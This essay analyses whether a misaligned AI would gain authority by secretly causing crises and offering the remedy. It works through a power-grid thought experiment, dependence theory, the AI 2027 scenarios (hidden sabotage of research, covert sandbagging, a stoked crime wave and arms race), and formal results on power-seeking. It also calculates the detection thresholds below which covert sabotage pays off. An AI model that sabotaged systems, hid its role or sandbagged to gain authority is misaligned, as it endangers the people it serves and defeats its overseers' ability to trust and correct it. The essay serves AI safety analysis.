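# Would a misaligned AI gain by manufacturing crises?

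## What a manufactured crisis is and what it is compared with

A manufactured crisis is a serious problem that an AI system deliberately causes so that people will turn to it for the remedy. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how AI systems might do harm and how to prevent it, worry that a system with goals its developers never intended might try to gain influence over the people who run it. In most accounts, the system either seizes control or slowly wins trust. Manufacturing a crisis gets less attention, and it is far from obvious that it would serve such a system better than the other routes.

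Suppose an electricity company puts an AI system in charge of maintenance on its grid. The system reads the sensors, schedules inspections and sends out crews, but a human engineer has to approve any change to how the equipment runs. Over several months the system secretly causes a handful of faults so that it will be given direct control of the equipment. Each time, it diagnoses the fault quickly and tells crews how to restore power. The managers think the faults are bad luck and that the system is handling them well. They also notice that waiting for the engineer's approval made the last two outages longer, so they drop the approval step and let the system control the equipment directly.

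### Goals, plans, power and expected value

The grid system in this example is a misaligned AI because it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would not endorse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word more loosely, for any propensity towards behaviour that conflicts with what developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole intend. By this definition, a system can be misaligned without having much of a goal. One of the report's examples is an early version of a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten, hack, expose and ruin them, which counts as misalignment because nobody had intended such output. Manufacturing a crisis requires more than unintended output, because the system has to pursue a goal over months.

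Manufacturing a crisis takes a planning agent, meaning a system that represents a future outcome and chooses actions because they lead to it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separates agentic planning from strategic awareness. A system with agentic planning makes plans from a model of the world and carries them out to reach its objectives, much as a traveller who wants to be in New York buys a ticket, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. A system has strategic awareness if that model is reasonably accurate about what power over people and surroundings would make possible. A power-grid system that can plan but lacks strategic awareness might schedule repairs very well without representing the fact that worried managers grant permissions.

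None of this requires a claim about inner experience. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, defines agency purely by behaviour, so a chess program has agency if it reliably steers towards checkmate whatever the opponent does. "Belief" can likewise mean just an estimate, within the system's model of the world, on which its choices depend. Not every loss of human control needs a planner, either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one that comes from the piecemeal adoption of AI.

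Power means the ability to bring about outcomes. Money, computing capacity, access to machinery and permission to make decisions are all forms of it. An AI system can seek power without any urge to dominate. Grey and Segerie describe a system that manages a company's supply chain and comes to favour backup suppliers, dedicated computing resources and no shutdowns at critical moments, because each of these helps the goods arrive. The grid system gains delegated authority, meaning permissions, access or decisions that people knowingly transfer to an AI system. The managers know they are giving it direct control, but they are wrong about why the faults happened.

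The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, with each result weighted by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of a prize worth 100, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 10, so a certain 15 is the better choice. A misaligned AI's own goals determine what counts as a prize and how much it is worth.

### The four conditions

A manufactured crisis meets four conditions:

1. The system causes the problem.
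2. It hides its part in causing it.
3. It offers the remedy.
4. It does all this to gain authority.

People have run similar schemes for a long time. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, defines a racketeer as someone who produces both a danger and, for a price, the shield against it. A legitimate protector supplies a needed shield but has little control over whether the danger appears. Tilly was writing about governments, which in his view often "simulate, stimulate, or even fabricate" threats of war. He offered the comparison as an analogy and admitted that he had almost no evidence for it, so the essay is useful for the distinction but can't show that such schemes usually benefit the people who run them. The classic racket also differs from the grid case in that a merchant who pays the local strongman generally knows who will smash the windows if he stops.

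Three other cases lack the first condition. In an exploited crisis, a storm might bring down the lines, and the system, which did not cause the failure, restores the power and asks for direct control. In an exaggerated threat, the system reports that a collapse is imminent when nothing has failed, or makes a small fault look like a large one. The weakness of this approach is that an engineer who inspects the equipment will find it sound, whereas a manufactured crisis involves a real fault. In a withheld solution, a fault arises by itself, and the system knows how to fix it but holds the fix back until the managers are desperate enough to agree to anything. The system did not cause the fault, so it only has to hide that it can fix it.

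If the system doesn't conceal its role, the scheme becomes blackmail, in which it tells the managers that it will cause outages unless they give it control. The chatbot's message to its user had this form, whatever produced it. Managers can try to switch off the source of a threat if they know what it is, but otherwise they may well be grateful to it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing AI systems that companies use internally, describes "scheming" as the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals by a system that pretends to be aligned. Manufacturing a crisis is a kind of scheming by this definition, but open blackmail isn't, because it is not covert.

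Causing harm without offering a remedy is plain sabotage, which creates no demand for the saboteur's services. It might still serve the system's goals by weakening an opponent or slowing a project. *AI Behind Closed Doors* mentions sabotage of safety research, which could prevent the development of better-aligned systems.

A crisis that an AI causes unintentionally is an accident, not a manufactured crisis. For example, an AI might schedule maintenance badly, overload a power line, and then help to restore it. Grey and Segerie list regional power cuts from AI failures among the local harms that AI can do. Accidents can also be very large. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explores how harms such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth might aggravate one another until they add up to a catastrophe, without anyone planning it. Carlsmith's contrast between passive damage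 and an adversary shows why the purpose matters. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A system that causes faults to gain authority can respond to what the managers do, and if the first outage doesn't persuade them to grant it, the system has a reason to cause another.

### Neglect, and profit as an afterthought

The definition is hard to apply in two cases. In one, sensor data show that a transformer is wearing out, and the maintenance system could order a replacement but doesn't. The transformer fails on a cold evening, and the system leads a quick recovery. It is unclear whether the system caused the fault, because it never tampered with anything.

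Whether the system's neglect counts as causing the failure should depend on what its job was. The company relied on it alone to look after the transformers, and the transformer would not have failed in service if the system had done that job. Neglect by whoever is responsible for prevention should therefore count as causing. If a forecasting model at another firm happened to hold the same data and did not report the problem, that would be closer to a withheld solution. A system with access to the data and a vague instruction to be helpful falls in between, and people will disagree about how to classify it.

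Because of the purpose condition, a missed inspection does not by itself count as a manufactured crisis. If the system skipped replacing the transformer because the budget was tight or because it misjudged the wear, the outage was an accident. It was a manufactured crisis only if the system let the transformer fail in order to gain authority. The drawback of this definition is that classifying an outage requires knowing the system's reasons, which are harder to establish for an omission than for an act.

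In the other case, the system does cause the faults, but for a different purpose. Suppose the company scores the system by the number of faults it fixes. The system starts causing small faults because fixing them raises its score, and it hides this because discovery would end the scoring. Grey and Segerie call this specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies a system's instructions as written but violates what people meant by them. Later, the managers are so impressed that they drop the approval step. The system has caused a problem, hidden its part, fixed it and ended up with more authority, but this is not a manufactured crisis because the system didn't cause the faults to gain that authority.

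A manufactured crisis can be distinguished from a fault caused by score-chasing by asking whether the system would have caused the fault if it had expected no new authority from it. The score-chaser would have. If it then learns that faults bring permissions and causes the next fault for that reason, that fault is manufactured, but the earlier ones still aren't. The test is less satisfying when either motive would have been enough by itself, because it doesn't count the fault as a manufactured crisis. Some readers will find that too lenient.

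The two systems look the same to the managers, but different changes would stop them. A better scoring rule removes the score-chaser's reason to cause faults but not the authority-seeker's.

### Where the idea has appeared

The clearest precedent is fictional. In the film *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), a computer virus spreads through servers worldwide, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff presses an Air Force general to activate Skynet, a military AI, to stop it. The general does so without either man knowing that the virus is Skynet. Activation gives Skynet the access it later uses against them. The plot fits the definition well, although the military, rather than Skynet itself, proposes the remedy.

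Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) describes something close to a manufactured crisis. Computers called Machines manage the world economy and begin to make apparent errors, which hurt people and companies with ties to a movement that opposes the Machines. One character concludes that the Machines are secretly making these errors on purpose, to protect their position for humanity's sake. This is covert sabotage rather than a manufactured crisis, because nobody turns to the Machines to repair the damage. It is also doubtful that the Machines are misaligned, since they act on a broad reading of a rule against harming people.

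Little has been written about this scenario outside fiction. A short post on an internet forum describes a rogue AI that creates or amplifies a crisis through disinformation, doctored data and existing social divisions, then presents itself as the only solution, possibly even to the threat of rogue AI. The post argues that people who think a disaster is imminent may overlook the risks of giving the AI more autonomy or access to critical systems. It cites a 2016 survey in which a third of Americans said they believed in a conspiracy invented for the survey. This is some evidence that an AI could get people to believe in an invented threat, but not that they would give authority to whoever offered to deal with it. The post also doesn't distinguish creating a crisis from amplifying one, or compare the plan with anything else the AI could do.

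### The rival strategies

A misaligned AI that wants more authority has at least four other ways to go about it.

Direct power-seeking means taking resources, access or control without waiting for people to hand them over. The grid system, for example, would break into the control software. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a larger-scale example, in which AGIs (artificial general intelligences, here with abilities beyond human level) design new weapons, get into the facilities that can make them, and use them to attack or extort people.

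The system could instead earn trust through useful work. It would maintain the grid well for years, until the managers dropped the approval step because nothing had gone wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* treats a similar route as a salient possibility: AGIs convince people that it is safe to deploy them widely, then use the positions they have reached. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, imagines a very patient version that embeds itself in energy grids, finance and healthcare while people come to depend on it for convenience and prosperity. Tilly similarly thought the best offer came from whoever supplied reliable protection at a low price. A company may prefer a system that keeps the power on to one with a long record of emergencies, even if it handled them well.

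Exploiting natural crises means waiting for a crisis the AI did not cause. Power grids fail without sabotage, and an AI that performs well during such a failure can ask for the same permissions as it could after a manufactured one, with no sabotage to hide.

The remaining alternative is open bargaining. The system tells its developers or the company that it has goals of its own and offers something, such as honest work or information about its flaws, in exchange for a concession. If what it offers is to refrain from doing harm, the bargaining becomes blackmail. Bargaining has a drawback for the AI because it reveals the misalignment to people who can retrain it.

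These strategies differ in how much people have to get wrong. Open bargaining requires no mistake. A system that earns trust, or steps in after a storm, needs people to misjudge its goals, although the work they see it do is real. A system that manufactures a crisis also needs people to be wrong about the cause of a physical event, which engineers, insurers and regulators have their own reasons to investigate. Direct power-seeking may depend on deception too, but only until the system has what it wants, and a strong enough system could do without it.

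### What would make the strategy attractive

A manufactured crisis is attractive to a misaligned AI if it has a higher expected value than every rival, measured by the AI's own goals and calculated from what the AI believes. Write M for manufacturing a crisis, D for direct power-seeking, T for earning trust through useful work, N for exploiting natural crises and B for open bargaining. The condition is then

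EV(M) > max{EV(D), EV(T), EV(N), EV(B)}.

A misaligned AI gains by manufacturing a crisis only if the expected value is higher than that of its best alternative, not just higher than that of doing nothing. A plan with an expected value of 20 is unattractive to a system that could get 25 by doing its job well.

The reference to belief matters because an AI's beliefs can be wrong. An AI that badly underestimates how often investigators trace faults may find the strategy attractive even when it is ruinous. So a proof that manufacturing crises is a poor strategy would show that a well-informed AI has better options, but it would not rule out an AI trying it.

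An AI can also manufacture a crisis while doing useful work, which changes the comparison. The grid system already does useful work, so its practical choice is whether to add a secret fault to a good record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good work alone would give it a 0.6 probability of winning direct control, that a well-timed fault would raise this to 0.8 if nobody found out, and that discovery would reduce it to zero. If d is the probability of discovery, the fault improves the system's chances only when (1 − d) × 0.8 is greater than 0.6, so d must be below 25 per cent. If good work alone would succeed with a probability of 0.78, d must be below 2.5 per cent. The easier it is for an AI to gain authority by being useful, the lower the risk of discovery must be for a manufactured crisis to improve its chances.

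## When dependence on an AI gives it power

A manufactured crisis is meant to make people need the AI that can end it. Whether that need gives the AI any power over them depends on what else they could do. The sociologist Emerson (1962) developed this idea into a simple theory in *Power-Dependence Relations*. He argued that power belongs to a relationship, not a person, so calling someone powerful means little without saying over whom. For example, the same manager can dominate a junior colleague and give way to a supplier.

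The theory describes two parties, A and B. B's dependence on A rises with how much B cares about goals that A can help or hinder, and falls as those goals become easier to reach without A. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson's central claim is that this power equals B's dependence on A:

Pab = Dba

One of Emerson's examples is a home builder who needs a loan. If there is only one lender in the area, a builder who badly wants the house will accept poor terms. When a second lender opens, the first loses power over the builder, even though the first lender hasn't changed. Emerson also counts the cost of using an alternative, so a second lender who charges twice as much makes less difference. He leaves open exactly how need and alternatives combine, so the theory can predict whether power will rise or fall but not by how much.

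An AI provider (a company that sells access to an AI system) is in the same position as the lender. An electricity company depends on its provider to the extent that it values quick repairs and can't get them from another provider, an older version of the software or its own engineers. Switching brings problems, such as moving years of sensor records and putting up with slow repairs while crews learn a new system. If these problems are serious, the provider can raise its prices and keep the customer.

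A customer's dependence on an AI service gives the provider power, but a misaligned AI doesn't automatically share in that power. The AI benefits if it can itself decide whether the service continues, if dependence makes people reluctant to switch it off, or if people give it new permissions because they rely on it.

### From crisis to leverage

The case for manufacturing a crisis rests on four premises:

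1. A crisis makes people need what the AI supplies.
2. People who need it come to rely on that AI.
3. Their reliance gives the AI leverage over them.
4. The leverage serves the AI's goals.

A crisis usually makes people care more about whatever has stopped working. After three outages in one winter, the electricity company will care more about quick repairs than it did in a quiet year, but it may not care more about the AI's repairs. The managers might decide they need new transformers or more crews. They might also settle for a less reliable supply and stop caring so much about quick repairs, which Emerson calls withdrawal. It is one of four ways he thought an unequal relationship could move back towards balance.

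Repeated outages also make a maintenance system look bad at its job, even if nobody suspects sabotage. A problem that appears to come from outside, such as a crime wave, increases the need for help without damaging the helper's record.

### Substitutes

A company that needs repairs doesn't depend on a particular AI if something else can do the job. The electricity company could hire a rival's model or go back to last year's version. Consumers also have plenty of alternatives. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report, gives a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app and more than a billion for Meta's assistant. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT's growth slowed in the autumn of 2025, after a backlash against the GPT-5 model and more competition. A hospital that has built its records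 system around one model can't switch as quickly as someone who types questions into a chatbot.

Replacing an AI with an older version can also put a company's lead at risk when a competitor is close behind. *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast published in April 2025, follows OpenBrain, an American company whose best system, Agent-4, is secretly misaligned. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and proposes going back to Agent-3, which is weaker. But a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and in one of the forecast's two endings an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

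Agent-4 also makes itself harder to replace by secretly underperforming on research that would lead to its replacement. In Emerson's terms, this reduces the alternatives to Agent-4 rather than increasing the need for it, and it doesn't require a crisis. It may well be the safer way to create dependence, since research projects often disappoint without anyone investigating. A crisis can even increase the alternatives. Emerson expected people who depended on a single lender to welcome new ones, and a company that has just been through a crisis has an urgent reason to sign up a second supplier.

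### One model, or AI in general

Relying on AI is different from relying on one model. A city might be unable to run its hospitals, traffic lights and tax office without AI but still able to replace any single system within a week. If a misaligned AI causes a crisis that persuades the city to buy more AI, the contract may go to a competing system, which would benefit while the AI that caused the crisis took all the risk of discovery.

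This matters less to the AI if the rival has the same goals. Two models that one company trained in similar ways might share goals, and then switching models would not remove the goals that caused the trouble. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does something similar when it designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain thinks it has moved on to a new system, but Agent-5 serves Agent-4. Models with different goals could also reach an agreement, as the American and Chinese systems in the scenario eventually do.

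So the number of suppliers doesn't show whether people have real alternatives. They do if they can choose among ten models with unrelated goals, but if all ten are copies of one misaligned model, switching between them doesn't help. It is hard to tell which is the case, because a model's goals are much harder to inspect than its performance.

### What the AI needs from people

Dependence usually runs both ways, and Emerson wrote a second equation for it:

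Pba = Dab

B has power over A to the extent that A depends on B. An AI system depends on people to make its chips, repair the buildings that house them, and supply its electricity. If it causes a long blackout, it may shut itself down too.

Emerson defines one party's power advantage as its power over the other minus the other's power over it, where each party's power equals the other's dependence on it. His theory doesn't supply a scale, but suppose we score dependence from 0 to 10, using invented numbers. If the electricity company's dependence on the grid system is 4 and the system's dependence on the company is 9, the system has a power disadvantage of 5. A successful crisis might raise the company's dependence to 7, but the system would still have a disadvantage of 2. If the crisis also damaged the equipment that powers the system's own computers, the system's dependence might rise to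 10 and its disadvantage to 3.

An AI at a disadvantage can still have power. In Emerson's view, opposing powers don't cancel out, so two parties who badly need each other can each have a great deal of control over the other. Gulati and Sytch (2007) likewise separate joint dependence between organisations, the sum of what each needs from the other, from how unequal those needs are. A crisis that makes people and an AI need each other more may bind them more closely without giving the AI an advantage.

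The balance of power between people and AI would change if machines could maintain themselves. In *AI 2027*, the first robot factories depend on human mines and shipments from the human economy, and the AIs don't turn on people until robots have taken over that work. An AI that expects to become self-sufficient has a reason to keep the infrastructure in good condition until then.

### Withholding the service

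Leverage, in the ordinary sense, requires a credible threat to stop helping. A striking electrician has leverage because the employer believes the strike will continue and can't quickly hire anyone else. A misaligned AI that refuses to work, or bargains openly, reveals its misalignment and risks being retrained or replaced. This is one reason Agent-4 mostly does what OpenBrain asks. If it stopped being useful, OpenBrain would notice and retrain it.

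The AI could instead work badly in secret, but this wouldn't serve as a threat, because people won't make a concession if they don't know anyone is asking for one. The AI could still cite its poor results as a reason to give it more access, which is close to what the grid system does with its outages.

Dependence can also protect an AI that never threatens anyone. In Emerson's theory, power exists even when nobody uses it. Officials in *AI 2027* come to feel that losing Agent-5 would be like losing a laptop and a best friend at once, so they have their own reasons not to switch it off. An AI that mainly wants to avoid being shut down might be content with this protection.

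An AI with larger ambitions needs authority it can use to pursue them, and authority has limits. Emerson gives the example of a university dean who can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean told the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the faculty would take the lecturer's side. The grid system has similarly limited authority after the managers let it control the equipment. It can open and close switches, but if it ordered the company to build it a data centre, people would question the order. Control of the switches helps the system only if it advances the system's goals directly or leads to something else that does.

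The four premises are therefore most plausible when the crisis appears to come from outside, no good substitute exists, the AI can survive the damage, and the authority it is offered is the kind it wants. These conditions could conceivably all hold at once, but few ordinary jobs for an AI meet them all.

### Reliance without a crisis

The most serious objection is that people are already coming to rely on AI without any crisis. OpenAI said in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 400 million in February 2025, and more than 100 million paying users, including business seats (IT之家, *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, 2026, a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg's coverage). These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many weekly users depend on ChatGPT and how many use it only for occasional questions.

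American firms are using more AI too. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the Census Bureau's business survey up to its release of 22 October 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7 per cent had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8 per cent of firms with 20 to 49 employees. AI use has risen steadily among firms of all sizes since February 2026. These figures can't be compared with the much lower ones from before November 2025, because the Bureau then broadened a question that had asked only about producing goods or services.

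A firm can use AI without depending on it, however. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69 per cent of firms used AI, but the executives' own use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a similar gap among 2,473 small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Most used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Graduates of such a programme are probably keener on new tools than most owners.

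One survey comes closer to measuring dependence by asking what users would lose. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) summarises a report by the US Chamber of Commerce in which 78 per cent of small businesses that use AI said that limiting access to it would slow their growth. The Chamber is a business lobby, and its report also presents state AI laws as a worry for small firms, so it had an interest in that answer. The question was also about AI in general, and a business that would suffer without AI might not care which company's AI it uses.

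These figures only partly support the objection. They show that use can spread quickly in ordinary conditions, but not that firms can no longer do without a particular model or have given one much authority. Still, an AI that wants people to depend on it can see that the trend favors it, and it would need a reason to interfere. Kulveit and colleagues, in their account of gradual disempowerment, describe how people could lose control through growing reliance on AI even if no AI were trying to take it.

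### Agent-4 and the value of a quiet record

*AI 2027* describes what a misaligned AI might do if it relied on being useful. In its scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any human, work at a company called OpenBrain. Agent-4 takes on the company's cybersecurity because it is the best candidate for the job, and before long it has significant control over day-to-day operations. It doesn't do anything dramatic, such as trying to escape its data centre, because as long as it seems aligned, the company will keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of the next system.

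That question is about escaping, but the same reasoning applies to causing crises, because both are conspicuous and put at risk a position that is improving anyway. *AI 2027* also lists some reasons why an AI might still try to escape. It might find it difficult to give its successor the right goals, or it might expect only a hasty, ineffective response if it were caught, because the company was in a race. An AI considering a manufactured crisis could make similar calculations.

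Agent-5 explicitly decides against something like a manufactured crisis. By the end of 2027 there is so much disruption that it could push events to breaking point and use the result as a pretext for a coup. It doesn't, because people could probably still shut it down. Instead, it works through existing institutions and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

Much of the trust in Agent-5 also comes from its calm record. The oversight committee gives it more autonomy partly because nothing bad has happened since the last scare, and the public stops listening to people who warned of disasters that never came. A manufactured crisis would have undone some of this even if nobody had traced it to the AI, because the people calling for caution could have pointed to it.

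*AI 2027* is a story and can't show how a real system would behave. It compares guessing the strategy of such systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. But it does describe a coherent path from usefulness to control, with no manufactured crisis in its early stages. OpenBrain does keep trusting Agent-4 largely because of an emergency, the race with China, but people started that race.

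### Military access

Later in the same ending, the AIs do stoke a conflict. By 2028 Agent-5 has almost complete autonomy within OpenBrain and has secretly agreed with its Chinese counterpart to support each other's interests against people. Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises weapons that can resist them. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Despite their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop, American commanders speed up the deployment of Agent-5. Both countries build vast arsenals, and the AIs eventually propose a peace deal that puts a single misaligned system in charge.

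The rivalry is an exploited crisis, because it existed before the AIs used it. The arms build-up is closer to a manufactured one, because the AIs help create the danger, hide their cooperation, and offer weapons and later peace. It's less clear how much they needed to do this. A summary of *AI 2027* calls the race an "excuse" for wider deployment and adds that people wanted to deploy the AI widely anyway.

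Even so, the episode suggests a reply to the objection that crises are unnecessary. Good work can remove limits that exist because people doubt an AI's ability, but it may not remove limits that exist because people think a human should decide, however good the AI is. An army may let an AI plan its fuel deliveries after a year without mistakes, but ten years of perfect deliveries might not persuade it to let the AI choose targets. It might agree to that if it feared an enemy that already let an AI choose targets, though it might also take the authority back once the emergency ended.

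The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a loose sequel to its *AI 2027*, applies this idea more directly. In this version, the US government orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, and China freezes its copies too. Both countries can do without Agent-4 because they have other advanced models. Agent-4 spreads copies of itself online and offers its services to governments that have no such alternative. It then secretly helps hackers, terrorists and criminal gangs, because desperate governments will be more willing to hand over power. Some governments bring Agent-4 into law enforcement, and crime falls sharply. Agent-4 also encourages international tension, and as that tension grows, many of these governments put it in charge of targeting for drones and missiles.

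The crime wave meets all four conditions for a manufactured crisis. The American response in the story also fits Emerson's theory. The US offers other countries a share of its computing capacity and access to a model it trusts more, which gives them an alternative, as a second lender would for a borrower. Many accept. Others refuse, partly because they would then depend on the US.

Agent-4 turns to crime only after losing its position at OpenBrain. This may be the most important detail, because a trusted AI has more to lose from manufacturing a crisis than one that people have already rejected. Suppose an AI has authority worth 50 to it and military access would be worth another 100. Good work alone gives it a 5 per cent chance of that access, and a crisis would raise the chance to 30 per cent, but it loses everything if people discover what it did. Without a crisis it can expect 50 + 5 =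 55. With one it can expect (1 − d) × (50 + 30), where d is the probability of discovery, so it gains only if d is below about 31 per cent. An AI with no authority left to lose compares 5 with (1 − d) × 30, and would gain even if d were 80 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on them very much.

The scenario also gives a reason to doubt that Agent-4 needed the crisis. Where governments refuse to give it access to their weapons, it breaks into whatever military software it can reach and installs backdoors to control it. An AI that can run a worldwide crime wave while mostly avoiding blame may be able to get much of what it wanted from the crisis by hacking instead.

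## Whether instrumental convergence favours making crises

The AIs in these stories want power, and many researchers expect real misaligned AIs to want it too, whatever their goals. Their reason is instrumental convergence, the claim that some intermediate goals, such as survival and resources, help with most final goals (things an agent wants for their own sake). *Instrumental Convergence*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book about superintelligent AI, compares AIs to drivers, who have many different destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel at some point.

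If the instrumental convergence thesis is true, a misaligned AI has a reason to want the authority that a manufactured crisis is supposed to bring. But it doesn't follow that the AI would manufacture a crisis to get it rather than seek it by legitimate means.

### The thesis

In two 2008 papers, Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would probably have "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea the form that most later writers use. He named five intermediate goals that would be useful across a wide range of final goals and situations: surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

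Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent system might want only to count the grains of sand on an island. It would still have reason to avoid shutdown, which would end its counting, and to want more computers. Power isn't on Bostrom's list, but later writers added it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that many, if not all, items on the list are forms of power or ways of getting it.

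Bostrom limited the thesis in two ways that matter for manufactured crises. He thought we could predict that an agent would pursue these intermediate goals, but not which actions it would take to reach them. He also thought that agents might not find it worthwhile to gather resources if they had no easy way to do so or faced rivals of similar strength. An AI that works under human supervision is often in that position.

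### Wanting power and paying for it

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together. Applied to power, they are:

- **Goal realisation:** power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably try to get power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

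Each claim is harder to establish than the one before it. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

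An AI could manufacture a crisis without catastrophic goal pursuit. The grid system, for example, only wants control of some switches. But a general interest in power isn't enough, because the system must also be willing to cut off people's electricity to get it. An AI could want power and still have another goal that rules this out, such as keeping hospitals supplied. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

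It is also unclear how much power an AI would want. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, doubts that existing accounts of what it means to promote a goal support the dangerous version of the thesis. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that how much power an AI would want depends on whether its goal has a natural end. An agent that wants to have fun tonight gains little from extreme power, but one that wants to maximise pleasure everywhere and for ever could gain a great deal. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals.

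### Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process, a model of a world with a fixed set of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, assigns a reward to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time.

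They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the total reward the best policy would collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience. It is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. The fraction at the front turns the total into something like an average reward per step.

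In the paper's main example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutting down, the agent receives the same reward for ever, which averages 1/2. The room on the right has two states, and the agent can settle in whichever is better. The higher of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the agent's power there is 2/3. The room on the left also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them and must keep leaving the other. Its power there is about 0.58 if it is very patient.

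The theorem generalises this to any reward function by considering every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If the agent's options on the right include a copy of all its options on the left, then going right is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as going left. In this sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open. Shutdown leaves only one option, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

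Turner and colleagues proved this for optimal policies and left extending the theory to policies produced by real training for future work. The result also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. If the agent cares only about the next state and the rewards are independent, it is equally likely to go left or right, however many options lie beyond. An AI whose goal ends with today's task may therefore have little use for authority it will receive next month.

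Control of the equipment would give the grid system more options, so the theorem suggests that most goals would favour having it. But the agent in the example can enter the room on the right just by choosing to, whereas the grid system has to get past its managers, and every way of doing so might fail.

### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney's model includes that kind of risk. His agent moves through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of a fixed set of outcomes. Each plan is therefore a lottery, a list of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent in a more powerful position can choose from a wider range of lotteries, and it picks the one with the highest expected utility, which is its average payoff by its own goals.

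Tarsney draws those goals at random to represent our ignorance about them. He treats all outcomes alike and rules out no set of goals in advance, except indifference between all the outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries. If a position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as more money or computing capacity might, the agent will choose it with probability 1.

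The agent will even run a risk to get there. Suppose its present position is worth v to it and a stronger position is worth V, but trying to reach the stronger one brings a probability p of a bad outcome worth b. The attempt is worthwhile if

p < (V − v)/(V − b).

When a stronger position would let the agent achieve more of whatever it wants, the value of that position (V) is greater than the value of its current one (v), so some risk is always worth taking to reach it. But instrumental convergence guarantees only that the gain is above zero, so the acceptable risk may be tiny. If V is 0.80, v is 0.79 and the value of failing (b) is 0, the agent should refuse any risk of failure above 1.25 per cent. A manufactured crisis might carry a much larger risk than that.

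Tarsney's main negative result is that many options can't be ranked by power unless we know something about the agent's goals. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might be in one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first position, because it can be sure of avoiding the outcome it dislikes. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, because it gets a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. We therefore can't tell which position a random agent would choose unless we know how likely it is to be easy or hard to please. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem.

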